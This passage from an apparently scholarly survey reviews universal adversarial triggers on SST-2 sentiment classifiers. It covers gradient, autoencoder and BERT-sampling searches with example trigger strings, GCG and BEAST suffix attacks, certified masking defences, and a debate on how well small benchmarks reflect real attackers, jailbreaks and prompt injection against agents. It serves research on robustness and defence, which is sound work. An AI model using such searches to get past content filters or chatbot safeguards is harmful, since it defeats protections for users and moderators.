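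ELMo needed a different attack because its embedding of a word changes with context, so there is no fixed table of word embeddings from which to choose a replacement. But ELMo builds words from characters, and the character embeddings are fixed. Wallace and colleagues therefore started from "aaaa" and searched for a single four-character word made of letters, digits and punctuation, with 20 candidates per position and a beam of three. The resulting strings do not look like English. They change the model's prediction on at least 42% of the reviews it had classified correctly, compared with at least 66% for "zoning tapping fiennes". This difference does not show that ELMo is more robust, because the ELMo attack added one word and the other added three.

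Wallace and colleagues ran the same search against SNLI models and GPT-2, changing little except the loss.

### How much the gradient and the reviews contribute

Low accuracy under attack could mean that the search is effective or that the classifier is easy to fool. To separate the two, Song and colleagues drew 256 random word sequences and kept the one that lowered accuracy most. With three words, the best random sequence left accuracy on positive reviews at 49.2%, while the gradient search lowered it to 18.9% on the same classifier. On negative reviews, the figures were 32.8% and 9.1%. A good part of the drop therefore needs no gradient, since trying a few hundred random strings will turn up one that causes errors in almost any classifier of this kind. The gradient search then cuts the remaining accuracy to roughly a third.

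The gradient search's advantage over random search shrinks when both may use the sentiment words that Wallace and colleagues barred. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed them, and their random search found "pointless sooooo lifeless", which left 11.3% of positive reviews correctly classified. Their gradient search found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which left 8.6%. Such strings are easy to find by chance, so they are weaker evidence of the gradient search's power.

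The search depends less on the reviews than on the gradient. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) ran it without any real text. They first used the classifier's own weights to generate substitutes for the reviews. Starting from a row of "the", they replaced one word after another by the linear rule until the classifier was as confident as possible that the text was positive. This produced texts such as "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". After generating 300 of them, they searched for a trigger that would make the classifier label them negative, then tested it on real reviews.

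The search without data found the trigger "useless endurance useless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. A search with real data found "worthless endurance useless", with the same result. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 8.1% without data and to 7.9% with it. These figures are much lower than the 29.1% and 23.6% in the original experiment, but the comparison with "zoning tapping fiennes" isn't fair because "useless" and "worthless" are plainly words of criticism. The similar results of the two searches do show that an attacker who has the model does not also need the data.

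Singla and colleagues' method requires a model's gradients but not its training data, so it fits an attacker who has downloaded a published model whose training data nobody released. They motivate the work with commercial services that keep their training data private, but those services return only a sentiment score, not the gradients the method needs.

Li and colleagues got a similar result with their single-review search. Of the 21 trigger words it found for SST-2 models, 16 also appeared in the triggers from the batch search. The overlap was only 12% on Yelp reviews, whose vocabulary is more than 40 times as large, so part of the agreement on SST-2 may come from its smaller vocabulary.

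### The same search used to help a model

Shin and colleagues, a group that included Eric Wallace, used the same procedure to search for strings that make a model more accurate. They used RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, and gave it no training on sentiment. After each SST-2 sentence they placed a few trigger words and a blank, and they used the model's prediction for the blank to classify the sentence as positive or negative.

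RoBERTa classified 85.2% of test sentences correctly with the hand-written prompt "this movie was" and 91.4% with the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The helpful string makes no more sense than the harmful ones because the search objective has no term for grammar or meaning, and among the trillions of possible strings, very few of those that strongly steer a model will be coherent English.

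### Fluent triggers from an autoencoder

A gibberish trigger is easy to detect. Song and colleagues found that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur an average of 14 times in the treebank, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. A filter could reject the trigger because its words are so rare. Later researchers therefore tried to make triggers read like natural English. Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the original search and filtered its candidates by part of speech, while other groups used a text generator to produce the words.

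Song and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a short vector and rebuilds the sentence from it. Theirs also had a generator, which turns random noise into vectors resembling those of real sentences. The autoencoder turns these vectors into text, so a list of random numbers $n$ yields a phrase that looks more or less like English, and slightly different numbers yield a different phrase. The attacker searches over these numbers, which can be changed in small steps, instead of searching over words.

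To know which way to move, the attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to $n$. The decoder, which writes out the phrase, stands in the way because it makes a hard choice of one word at each position. Song and colleagues got past it with a version of the Gumbel-softmax trick, which lets gradients pass through as if the choice were a smooth blend of words. Each step is then

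$$n_{s+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_{\epsilon}(n_0)}\left[ n_s + \eta \nabla_{n_s} \mathcal{L}(F(x'), y) \right]$$

Here $x'$ is the trigger followed by a review, $F$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $\eta$ is the step size. The plus sign means that the step raises the loss on the correct label, which pushes the classifier toward the other label when there are only two. If a step takes the noise further than $\epsilon$ from its starting value $n_0$, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back to that distance. This limit is needed because the autoencoder writes passable English only for the kind of noise it saw in training. Increasing $\epsilon$ strengthens the attack but makes the phrases less coherent. Song and colleagues chose a value of 10.

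They ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 random starting points. For each resulting trigger, they added the classifier's accuracy under attack to 0.05 times GPT-2's loss on the phrase, a rough measure of how unlikely the wording is, and chose the trigger with the lowest total. Favoring plausible wording barely weakened the attack. Choosing by accuracy alone would have lowered the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews under the eight-word attack only from 8.6% to 7.7%. Among the 256 candidates for that attack, effectiveness and fluency were practically uncorrelated, so an attacker who generates enough candidates can find one that is both effective and fluent.

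The next table gives accuracy on SST-2 test reviews with their triggers, with triggers from the original search on the same classifier, and with the best of 256 random word sequences. Without a trigger, the classifier got 89.0% of positive and 82.6% of negative reviews right.

| Words | Reviews | Song and colleagues | Original search | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | positive | 43.0% | 18.9% | 49.2% |
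| 3 | negative | 20.0% | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| 5 | positive | 25.9% | 10.7% | 47.2% |
| 5 | negative | 17.1% | 5.3% | 23.9% |
| 8 | positive | 27.0% | 15.5% | 41.6% |
| 8 | negative | 8.6% | 2.9% | 20.1% |

Fluency makes triggers less effective in every row, and the loss is largest for short triggers on positive reviews, where "but neither the" does only slightly better than random words. The best three-word result is "combined energy efficiency", a phrase that could appear in a newspaper and makes the classifier label four out of five negative reviews as positive. Longer triggers, such as the eight-word "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", are less convincing as English. On positive reviews, both methods did worse with eight words than with five, which suggests that these searches find good triggers but not the best ones.

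Song and colleagues then asked crowd workers to judge the triggers. Shown a pair, 77.8% picked the autoencoder's trigger as more natural than the one from the original search, and 10.9% picked the other. When both triggers were attached to a real text, 61.2% preferred the autoencoder's and 21.7% the original. Since the original triggers are gibberish, these comparisons are weak evidence that the autoencoder's triggers look natural. In a separate test, workers saw one text at a time and said whether it was natural. They accepted 83.1% of untouched texts, 44.3% of texts with an autoencoder trigger and 22.8% of texts with a trigger from the original search. The 44.3% may overstate how often a careful reader would miss the trigger, since workers earned one cent per judgement and had little reason to read closely.

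### Fluent triggers by Gibbs sampling

*Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) takes its trigger words from BERT, a masked language model trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT does not write text from left to right, but *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (Wang and Cho, 2019) had shown how to generate sentences from it with Gibbs sampling, a general technique for drawing a combination of many variables by redrawing one at a time while holding the rest fixed.

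To generate a trigger, the program starts with a row of blanks. It picks a position at random, hides the word or blank there, uses BERT to compute how probable each word is in that position, and draws a word according to those probabilities. Then it picks another position and repeats the process. After many rounds the words begin to fit together, because each was drawn based on the others.

Drawing words from BERT would by itself give harmless phrases. Zhang and colleagues added a step after each draw, in which the program either accepts the new word or goes back to the old one, depending on the classifier's loss and accuracy over a batch of reviews with the trigger in front. BERT keeps the wording plausible while the acceptance rule pushes it toward words that fool the classifier. Zhang and colleagues do not give a formula for the rule. As they describe the steps, the attacker needs the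 classifier's outputs but not its gradients, which would make the method usable in more situations than the original search.

The theory behind the sampler is weaker than Wang and Cho first thought. They had treated BERT as a Markov random field, a model in which all the word-by-word probabilities come from a single distribution over whole sentences. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) cites later work by Goyal and colleagues showing that the procedure does not sample from that field. This matters little for an attack, since a trigger only has to read well and fool the classifier. The quality of BERT's writing is a more practical limit. When Wang and Cho had people rate the fluency of generated sentences on a four-point scale, the smaller BERT model averaged 2.65 and the larger one 2.37, while OpenAI's first GPT model averaged 2.80.

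Zhang and colleagues tested their triggers on 500 positive and 500 negative SST-2 reviews that their LSTM classifier had classified correctly. "Speedy empty constraints both on aimlessly" flipped the classifier's prediction on 80.1% of the positive reviews, and "genius ensemble plays a variety scripts dealing with disease" flipped it on 74.0% of the negative ones. Triggers from the original search flipped 89.1% and 84.3% on the same classifier, about ten points more. Song and colleagues reported a similar drop for their eight-word triggers, but the two groups attacked different classifiers and measured success differently.

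Human judges compared 50 pairs of triggers, with five judgements per pair. They favoured Zhang and colleagues' trigger over one from the original search in 78.6% of answers, and in 71.4% when a real review followed. These shares are close to those in the autoencoder study and have the same limitation, because the alternative was a string like "wannabe hip timeout timeout ill infomercial". Zhang and colleagues did not test whether readers would accept their triggers as natural on their own.

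## The case for small classification benchmarks

Every SST-2 review has a label, and the classifier either outputs that label or doesn't, so Song and colleagues could measure how much strength a trigger loses when it has to read like English. Defenders of small benchmarks start with this advantage, then add that the models are open and take little compute to retrain, and that a model that fails an easy test can hardly be robust in general.

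### Counting success without a judge

A chatbot's answer to a harmful request has no correct label to check it against, and paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive. Researchers therefore usually have another language model, called a judge, decide whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable these judges are. It ran five kinds of attack on four open models and had people rate 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other automatic judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

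The errors also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, an attack that samples many responses and keeps the worst had the highest success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The near-chance result probably understates judges' accuracy on ordinary output, since the sample left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But a reported success rate counts only flagged responses, so errors on those matter most.

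Scoring a trigger on SST-2 requires no judge, as long as the trigger doesn't change what the review means. Arockiaraj and colleagues still scored triggers this way in 2026, comparing accuracy on the same development sentences with and without the trigger.

### Shared tools and cheap retraining

Even with an agreed score, attacks can be hard to compare if each research group uses its own code, models and sample of sentences. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a free toolkit meant to fix this. The toolkit builds every attack from four parts: a goal, a set of constraints on the altered text, a way of generating changes, and a search method. For example, its version of HotFlip's word swaps uses the gradient to generate possible changes and a beam search to select among them.

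TextAttack started with 16 attacks and 82 trained models, and its documentation now lists 24 attacks. According to its package page, one command downloads a BERT model trained on SST-2 and attacks it. TextAttack's developers warn in the documentation against comparing the ready-made attacks directly, because their constraints differ. An attack may succeed more often only because it is allowed to change the text more. None of the 24 is a universal trigger, so the toolkit has done more to standardize attacks on single inputs than universal ones.

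Morris and colleagues also used SST-2 to study the effect of training a model on attacked examples. They retrained a small LSTM with 3,000 training examples against either DeepWordBug, which garbles characters, or TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, such as "spotless" for "perfect".

| Training | No attack | Under DeepWordBug | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 23.5% | 2.2% |
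| Against DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.2% | 44.7% | 13.4% |
| Against TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.9% | 40.1% | 29.6% |

Training against either attack makes the model somewhat more robust to both, but training against TextFooler also lowers ordinary accuracy by 15 points. An experiment like this requires training the same model several times with one thing changed. That is easy with a small classifier, but a single training run of a large general-purpose model can cost millions of dollars.

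### What a failure on an easy test implies

The best-known version of the argument comes from image research, where the standard test lets an attacker change each pixel by a tiny amount. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this threat model "highly limited" and accept that passing the test does not make a model safe from realistic attacks. They still consider the test useful because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too.

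Applied to a trigger on SST-2, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model that is robust to real attackers withstands everything those attackers can do.
2. Real attackers can find a short string and add it to a text.
3. Adding such a string makes this model give wrong answers.
4. Therefore this model is not robust to real attackers.

The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises. Premise 3 requires a valid attack, which on SST-2 means a trigger that doesn't change the correct label. Otherwise the model's new answer may be correct.

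Premise 2 requires the attack to be relevant. Anyone can paste three words in front of a review, but Wallace and colleagues needed the classifier's gradients to find those words. Carlini and colleagues note that resisting an attacker with white-box access implies resisting one with black-box access, but not the reverse, so a model may fail the SST-2 test and still withstand an attacker who never sees its weights. A defender of the benchmark therefore has to show that the attacker could get the weights, find the words by querying the model, or transfer them from another model.

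The conclusion also applies only to the model that failed. Nobody deploys the 2019 LSTM that "zoning tapping fiennes" fools, and most people who cite such results care about other systems. To apply the results to those systems, they have to infer that a training method or defence that doesn't work on an easy task won't work on a hard one. This inference is plausible but not logically guaranteed, and it depends on whether the small task is in fact easier to defend.

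### Three reasons to measure robustness

How much this matters depends on why someone runs the test. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons: to protect a system from attackers, to learn how badly a model can fail in the worst case, and to measure how far machines are from human abilities.

SST-2 is least useful for defending a particular system. Someone who wants to protect a spam filter, for example, has to model the people who send spam, including what they know and what they gain, and film reviews provide little information about them.

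An attacker's search is much better than random testing for finding out how badly a classifier can fail, whether or not anyone would ever attack it. The search looks directly for rare failures, which random testing can miss almost completely. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. On SST-2, the gradient search lowered accuracy much further than the best of Song and colleagues' random strings.

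One advantage of SST-2 is that Nangia and Bowman measured human accuracy on it. But they used unaltered sentences, so a fair comparison between people and models would also require people to label the reviews with triggers attached.

Carlini and colleagues want a precise threat model for all three purposes, because without one no experiment could show a claim of robustness to be wrong. For example, finding three words that lower a classifier's accuracy below 80% would refute the claim that it keeps 80% accuracy whatever three words come first, but the claim that the classifier is safe is too vague to refute this way.

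### The argument for well-defined sub-problems

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to general-purpose language models in *Position*. They argue that research on attacks has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, even though the older, simpler ones remain largely unsolved after a decade.

The problems are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and almost any input may count as an attack. Someone could ask a chatbot to repeat a harmful sentence and call it a successful attack, though it would reveal no new weakness. The problems are harder to solve because an attacker can no longer just follow the gradient of a clear objective. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find stronger attacks than automatic searches do, which leaves defenders without a reliable way to generate the worst cases they should prepare for. Results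 are harder to evaluate because judges are unreliable and companies change their models without notice. A defence can also score well by making a chatbot refuse nearly everything, so researchers have to measure how useful the chatbot remains, and there is no single test for usefulness.

Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers should state whether a paper aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. A loosely defined attack can be worth publishing to expose a security problem when the harm is clear. For scientific understanding, they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, on which researchers can measure progress and build on each other's results. They see little hope for the broader problems if the field can't make progress on these sub-problems.

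They do not discuss SST-2, so applying their advice to it is an inference. The advice fits in most respects, since SST-2 has fixed labels, a fixed test set and many open models. It fits less well for limits on the attacker. Allowing only tiny pixel changes nearly guarantees that a picture still shows the same thing, but allowing only three added words doesn't guarantee that a review still means the same thing. Triggers on SST-2 are a well-defined problem only once someone specifies which words are allowed.

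Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, independently reached much the same view. They suggest narrow tasks on which a program can detect success, such as making a model write slurs. They also propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden string. Researchers would know in advance that a successful input exists, so a search that found nothing would have failed. SST-2 lacks this advantage because nobody knows how good the best possible trigger is. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tried a similarly narrow task on chat models. They found defences that could not reliably stop a model from writing the word "purple", which gave little reason to trust those defences with anything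 subtler.

Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views. One is that the field was right to drop toy problems and study real security in its full complexity. They give jailbreaks limited to fixed-length prefixes, which are close to universal triggers, as an example of an artificial problem that researchers could have defined but mostly chose not to. Another view is that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough in practice. They agree that these layers protect users but worry that outsiders cannot properly test complicated, secret systems. A third is that newer models are already harder to attack. They reply that this may reflect progress on the average case, with little improvement in the worst case.

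The remaining objection, and the most important for SST-2, is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than fixing a classifier. A chatbot should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context, whereas a classifier has to output "negative" for some reviews and "positive" for others. Rando and colleagues answer that people can obtain the same information in many ways, for example by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. I think the objection is still partly right, because a sentiment classifier normally has to label every review, while a chatbot can decline a suspicious request. Schwinn and colleagues also acknowledge strong results from filters that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A method that fails on SST-2 might therefore do better where refusing is an option, which weakens the inference from failure on the easy task to failure on the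 hard one.

Schwinn and colleagues raise two more objections to their own position. Solutions to small problems may become obsolete as models improve, and simplified tests may draw attention away from how real attackers behave. The next section is mainly about the second objection.

### Proving that a trigger cannot work

An attack shows that accuracy can fall to a certain level, but a stronger attack might lower it further. Certified robustness gives a lower bound on accuracy by proving, either with certainty or with a stated probability, that no change within a defined set can alter a prediction. The proof needs an exact description of the permitted changes and of what counts as an error, and a small classification task supplies both.

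*CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is about certificates against universal triggers. It starts from random masking, an existing method that makes many copies of a text, hides random words in each, classifies all the copies and takes the majority vote.

Suppose a text has 20 words and the program hides 14 of them in each copy. If an attacker replaces one word, the new word is visible in only 30% of the copies, and the other 70% look exactly as they did before. A label that had more than 80% of the votes must therefore still have more than half. In general, if a text has $h$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker replaces $d$, a label with a share $p$ of the votes is safe when

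$$p - \left(1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}\right) > \frac{1}{2}$$

The fraction is the share of copies in which every replaced word is hidden. There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Lou and colleagues estimate $p$ from a sample of 1,000. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker replaces more words. If the attacker replaces two words in the same example, at least one is visible in 52% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote does not guarantee the label. To cover three replaced words, the program has to hide 17 of the 20 words, and the label then needs more than 90% of the votes, which is hard to reach because few reviews make their sentiment clear in three random words.

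Triggers are also hard to stop. Lou and colleagues explain that an attack on a single input depends on the exact wording of the whole text, so hiding almost any word can break it, while a trigger keeps working unless the program hides the trigger. In their SST-2 tests, hiding 70% of the words cut the success rate of DeepWordBug, a single-input attack, from 93.0% to 45.2%. The success rate of triggers made with Wallace and colleagues' method fell only from 96.9% to 79.9%.

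Their solution is to train a second model to write short prompts that keep the classifier, RoBERTa, accurate on masked reviews. The classifier labels each masked copy of a review by a vote across the five best prompts, then labels the review by a vote across its copies. The table shows the results against Wallace and colleagues' triggers.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
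|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 96.9% | 53.0% |
| Random masking | 80.8% | 79.9% | 60.2% |
| CR-UTP | 85.5% | 50.6% | 75.9% |

Without a defence, accuracy under attack is still 53.0%, probably because this column covers both classes and the trigger can flip predictions for only one of them. CR-UTP lowers the attack's success rate by 46 points, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy by seven points.

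These figures show how the defence did against particular triggers and are not certificates. By the calculation above, hiding 70% of a 20-word text can certify it against at most one replaced word. Lou and colleagues say their method raises certified accuracy, the share of texts with a correct and provably stable label, by about 15 points over earlier work, but they acknowledge that certified accuracy remains below ordinary accuracy. The method's advantage over plain masking is also uncertain, because they report plain masking's ordinary accuracy in a test with another universal attack, TrojLLM, as 80.9% in one table and 70.5% in another.

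Later methods change how the copies differ from the original. *CluCERT* (2025) fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, which leaves more text for the classifier to use, and *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at a variable rate. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies texts against a limited edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions as well as replacements. This suits triggers better than the calculation above because a trigger adds words rather than replacing them. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) deals with backdoor triggers and concentrates the random changes where the trigger is most likely to be.

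### Robustness and model size

Small tasks also let researchers compare models of very different sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied whether larger models are harder to attack. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, using 20,000 examples per task.

Chatbot tasks would not have allowed such a range of model sizes, because researchers can't test whether an attack breaks a model's refusals if the model already complies with harmful requests. When Howe and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 chat models harmful requests, only those with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% before any attack. By contrast, even the smallest Pythia model already identified spam with 98% accuracy.

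Howe and colleagues used six classification tasks, none of which was SST-2. Four were spam detection, IMDB film reviews, and two tasks based on human judgements of helpful and harmless chatbot replies. The other two were artificial: checking whether two passwords match and whether one word is longer than another. The Qwen2.5 models did only the first four. Each attack added a suffix to the text. One tried random tokens, another, BEAST, built up the suffix token by token, and the strongest, GCG, used gradients much as the trigger search does. Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each text, so its suffixes were not universal. An attacker who can tailor the suffix to each text should do at least as well as one who must reuse it, so these success rates probably overstate what a universal suffix of the same length could achieve.

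Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On IMDB reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat harder to attack on IMDB and the harmlessness task but not on spam. Testing only on IMDB would have made the effect of size look much more consistent than it was across the six tasks.

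Attacks succeeded steadily more often as attackers used more computation, whatever the size of the model. Training on attacked examples cut attack success rates on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Large models needed fewer examples than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation. At any given size, attackers had the advantage because they could maintain their success rate by less than doubling their computation when the defender doubled the computation spent on this training. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

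Howe and colleagues found that after training against suffixes, the larger models also resisted strings inserted near the end of the text, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning, where triggers usually go. They ran the test at the beginning only once because of its cost, so that result is tentative.

Howe and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests and used GPT-4o to score the replies. Larger chat models were consistently more robust. The researchers think this is because the chat models, unlike the classifiers, had already gone through safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example. If so, the irregular classifier results apply to models without safety training and are a poor guide to how size affects a finished chatbot.

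## The case that these benchmarks say little about real attackers

Nobody has an obvious reason to make a classifier label one positive sentence about a film as negative, and SST-2 doesn't specify an attacker, a victim or the cost of an attack. Critics of small benchmarks also argue more broadly that real attackers see less of the model than the trigger search does, are free to change far more of the text, and can usually find an easier method. If the critics are right, this weakens the argument that a model that fails an easy test will also fail a hard one, because SST-2 poses a different problem from the one real attackers face and may not be the easier of the two.

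### What the attacker wants and may do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this criticism of image research in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Well over fifty papers on defences had used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the data set and may alter it only slightly. Many presented their defences as security improvements. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no convincing case.

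They ask researchers to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the model, whether the two sides can respond to each other's moves, and which inputs the attacker may submit. They distinguish five degrees of freedom over the input:

- Changes to a given input that no person could detect.
- Visible changes to a given input that keep its content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright detector, since the viewers want to see the fight and don't mind.
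- Any input that looks genuine, such as a disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards.
- Any input that carries certain content. A spam email has to contain the advertisement, but the spammer can write the rest from scratch.
- Any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

A trigger on SST-2 fits the second description best, but the attacker is also limited to adding a few words. Spammers don't have that limit. Even in Wallace and colleagues' example of a fake news article that has to pass a filter, its writer could rewrite the whole article.

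Attackers with more freedom often don't need a clever method. Image researchers commonly described an attacker who fools a self-driving car by adding subtle markings to a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. They also describe a "test set attack", where the attacker changes nothing and waits for an input that the model already gets wrong. The classifier fooled by the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" misclassifies about 14% of ordinary test sentences, so an attacker who could choose the sentence would succeed without a trigger after about seven tries on average.

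Defences that lower ordinary accuracy make this simple attack easier, so their value depends on how often attacks occur. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example from image research in which one defence was worthwhile only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. CR-UTP, the masking defence described in the previous section, loses 7 points of accuracy on ordinary reviews and gains 22.9 on reviews with a trigger. If all errors are equally harmful, the same calculation gives it a threshold of about 23%. Nobody can say whether 23% is realistic for SST-2, because the dataset has no attackers.

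Image research also tests the hope, shared by Rando and colleagues, that solutions to small problems will carry over to larger ones. Small pixel changes were meant to be such a toy problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions just optimised the toy measure and did not seem to help under other threat models. When Gilmer's team changed only the unimportant background pixels in images of handwritten digits, which left every digit readable, the accuracy of the strongest defence fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and without access to the model's weights.

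### Attackers who need not hide their changes

Many researchers who work on text have assumed that an attack must escape human notice. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), recommends that practical attacks be unnoticeable and grammatical, and *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats going unnoticed as a requirement.

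Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject, for security work, the assumption that adversarial changes should be hard to notice. Someone who wants to post an insult on a moderated site needs to get it past the filter in a form the target can understand, even if the target notices the odd spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore put fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries ahead of small changes and good grammar. They accept that fluency has some value for spam and fake news, which get a better response when they read naturally.

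By this standard, much of the work on fluent triggers has a secondary goal, although fluency can still help a trigger get past an automatic filter for rare words.

Chen and colleagues also object to how much access researchers give their attackers. The person posting the insult sees only whether the site accepts it, not the filter's confidence or gradients. In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) argue that only an insider could have the full access that many studies assume. That argument was stronger when companies kept nearly all their models private. A company that builds its filter on a downloadable model gives outsiders much of what they need for a gradient search.

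Evidence from inside a company supports the critics. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and concluded that the usual kind of adversarial example was not a significant concern for those systems. Cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the flaws they found were in the code that combined the outputs of several models, which no test of a single classifier could reveal. Even with full knowledge of a system, they seldom broke it on the first attempt, so they suggest that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. A trigger search on SST-2 has no such limit on how often it can run the classifier. However, their examples come mainly from computer vision and predate today's chatbots and agents.

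### Data sets with a plausible attacker

Chen and colleagues call sentiment analysis irrelevant to security and propose replacing it with Advbench, a collection of ten existing data sets for five tasks. (A later set of harmful instructions for testing chatbots has the same name, usually written AdvBench.) They attacked a BERT classifier on each data set, letting the attacker see only the classifier's decisions. They tested five published attacks, one of them at two strengths, against their own method, ROCKET. ROCKET is a collection of simple tricks modelled on what ordinary users do. The table shows attack success rates.

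| Task | Data set | What the classifier has to tell apart | ROCKET | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN | trusted news from satire, hoaxes and propaganda | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Misinformation | SATNews | verified news from satire | 4.4% | 30.6% |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | verified from unverified product reviews | 38.7% | 43.0% |
| Disinformation | CGFake | human from computer-generated reviews | 97.2% | 94.6% |
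| Toxic text | HSOL | hateful or offensive tweets from others | 72.4% | 85.4% |
| Toxic text | Jigsaw2018 | toxic Wikipedia comments from others | 64.2% | 57.6% |
| Spam | SpamAssassin | spam from legitimate email | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Spam | Enron | spam from legitimate email | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | sensitive from other company emails | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Sensitive information | FAS | sensitive from other company emails | 82.0% | 92.4% |

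ROCKET has the highest success rate on only four of the ten data sets, but it needs few queries and usually keeps the message intact. BERT-Attack, its closest rival on most of the data sets, needed between about 140 and 5,100 queries per text, and human judges found that it often destroyed the attacker's intended meaning.

The spam results are the strongest evidence against using SST-2 as a stand-in for security tasks. DeepWordBug, the attack that garbles characters, succeeded on 93.0% of inputs in Lou and colleagues' SST-2 experiment but on at most 0.1% of emails in the spam experiment. Emails are much longer than SST-2 sentences, so a few changes leave most of the evidence the classifier uses intact. The two experiments also used different models and gave the attacker different access, so the data set cannot explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who relied on the SST-2 figure would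 greatly overestimate the danger to this spam classifier.

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) later found the same unevenness on eight of the Advbench data sets. When allowed ten queries per text, the five older attacks almost never succeeded on spam. The paper's own method, which makes no queries and works on a substitute model trained for the same task, succeeded on 54.6% of EDENCE texts but only 0.7% of Enron emails. Even the higher figure may overstate the method's success, because it keeps the first half of a text and writes a new ending, which could drop the attacker's message.

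Advbench also has weaknesses. Satirists have little reason to pass their articles off as verified news to get past a filter. The spam classifier is given only the body of an email, though a real filter can also use the subject and the sender's address. Chen and colleagues tested only one model, BERT, on ten data sets, so their results don't cover any deployed filter.

### Four settings compared

The next table compares the trigger attack on SST-2 with three attacks that people have a reason to carry out. The last column describes a prompt injection against an AI agent.

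| | Trigger on SST-2 | Spam sent past a filter | Abuse sent past moderation | Instructions hidden in a page that an agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | a wrong label | a sale or a fraud | to hurt or provoke someone | to make the agent serve the attacker |
| Access | weights and gradients during the search | at most, whether the email arrives | whether the post appears | usually no weights, but often the same public product |
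| What may change | a few words in front of a fixed review | anything except the offer | anything except the insult | anything on a page the attacker controls |
| Who reads the text | nobody | a recipient who has to believe it | the target and other users, who may report it | the agent, and often no person |
| Sign of success | the label flips | the email arrives and someone responds | the post stays up and people understand it | the agent carries out the instruction |
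| Cost of one missed attack | none | usually small, but large for a successful fraud | harm to a person until someone removes the post | possibly leaked data or deleted files |

An SST-2 result is relevant to two of these rows. All four attackers can add a few words to a text, so the result covers a small part of what the other three may change. It also covers the first step toward success for the spammer and the abuser, who both need a classifier to give the wrong label, but not the second step, in which a person reads the message. The access row matches only when the attacker can download the target model or a similar one. SST-2 results provide no information for the rows on goals, readers and costs. The match is poorest for the agent, which chooses among many possible actions instead of two labels.

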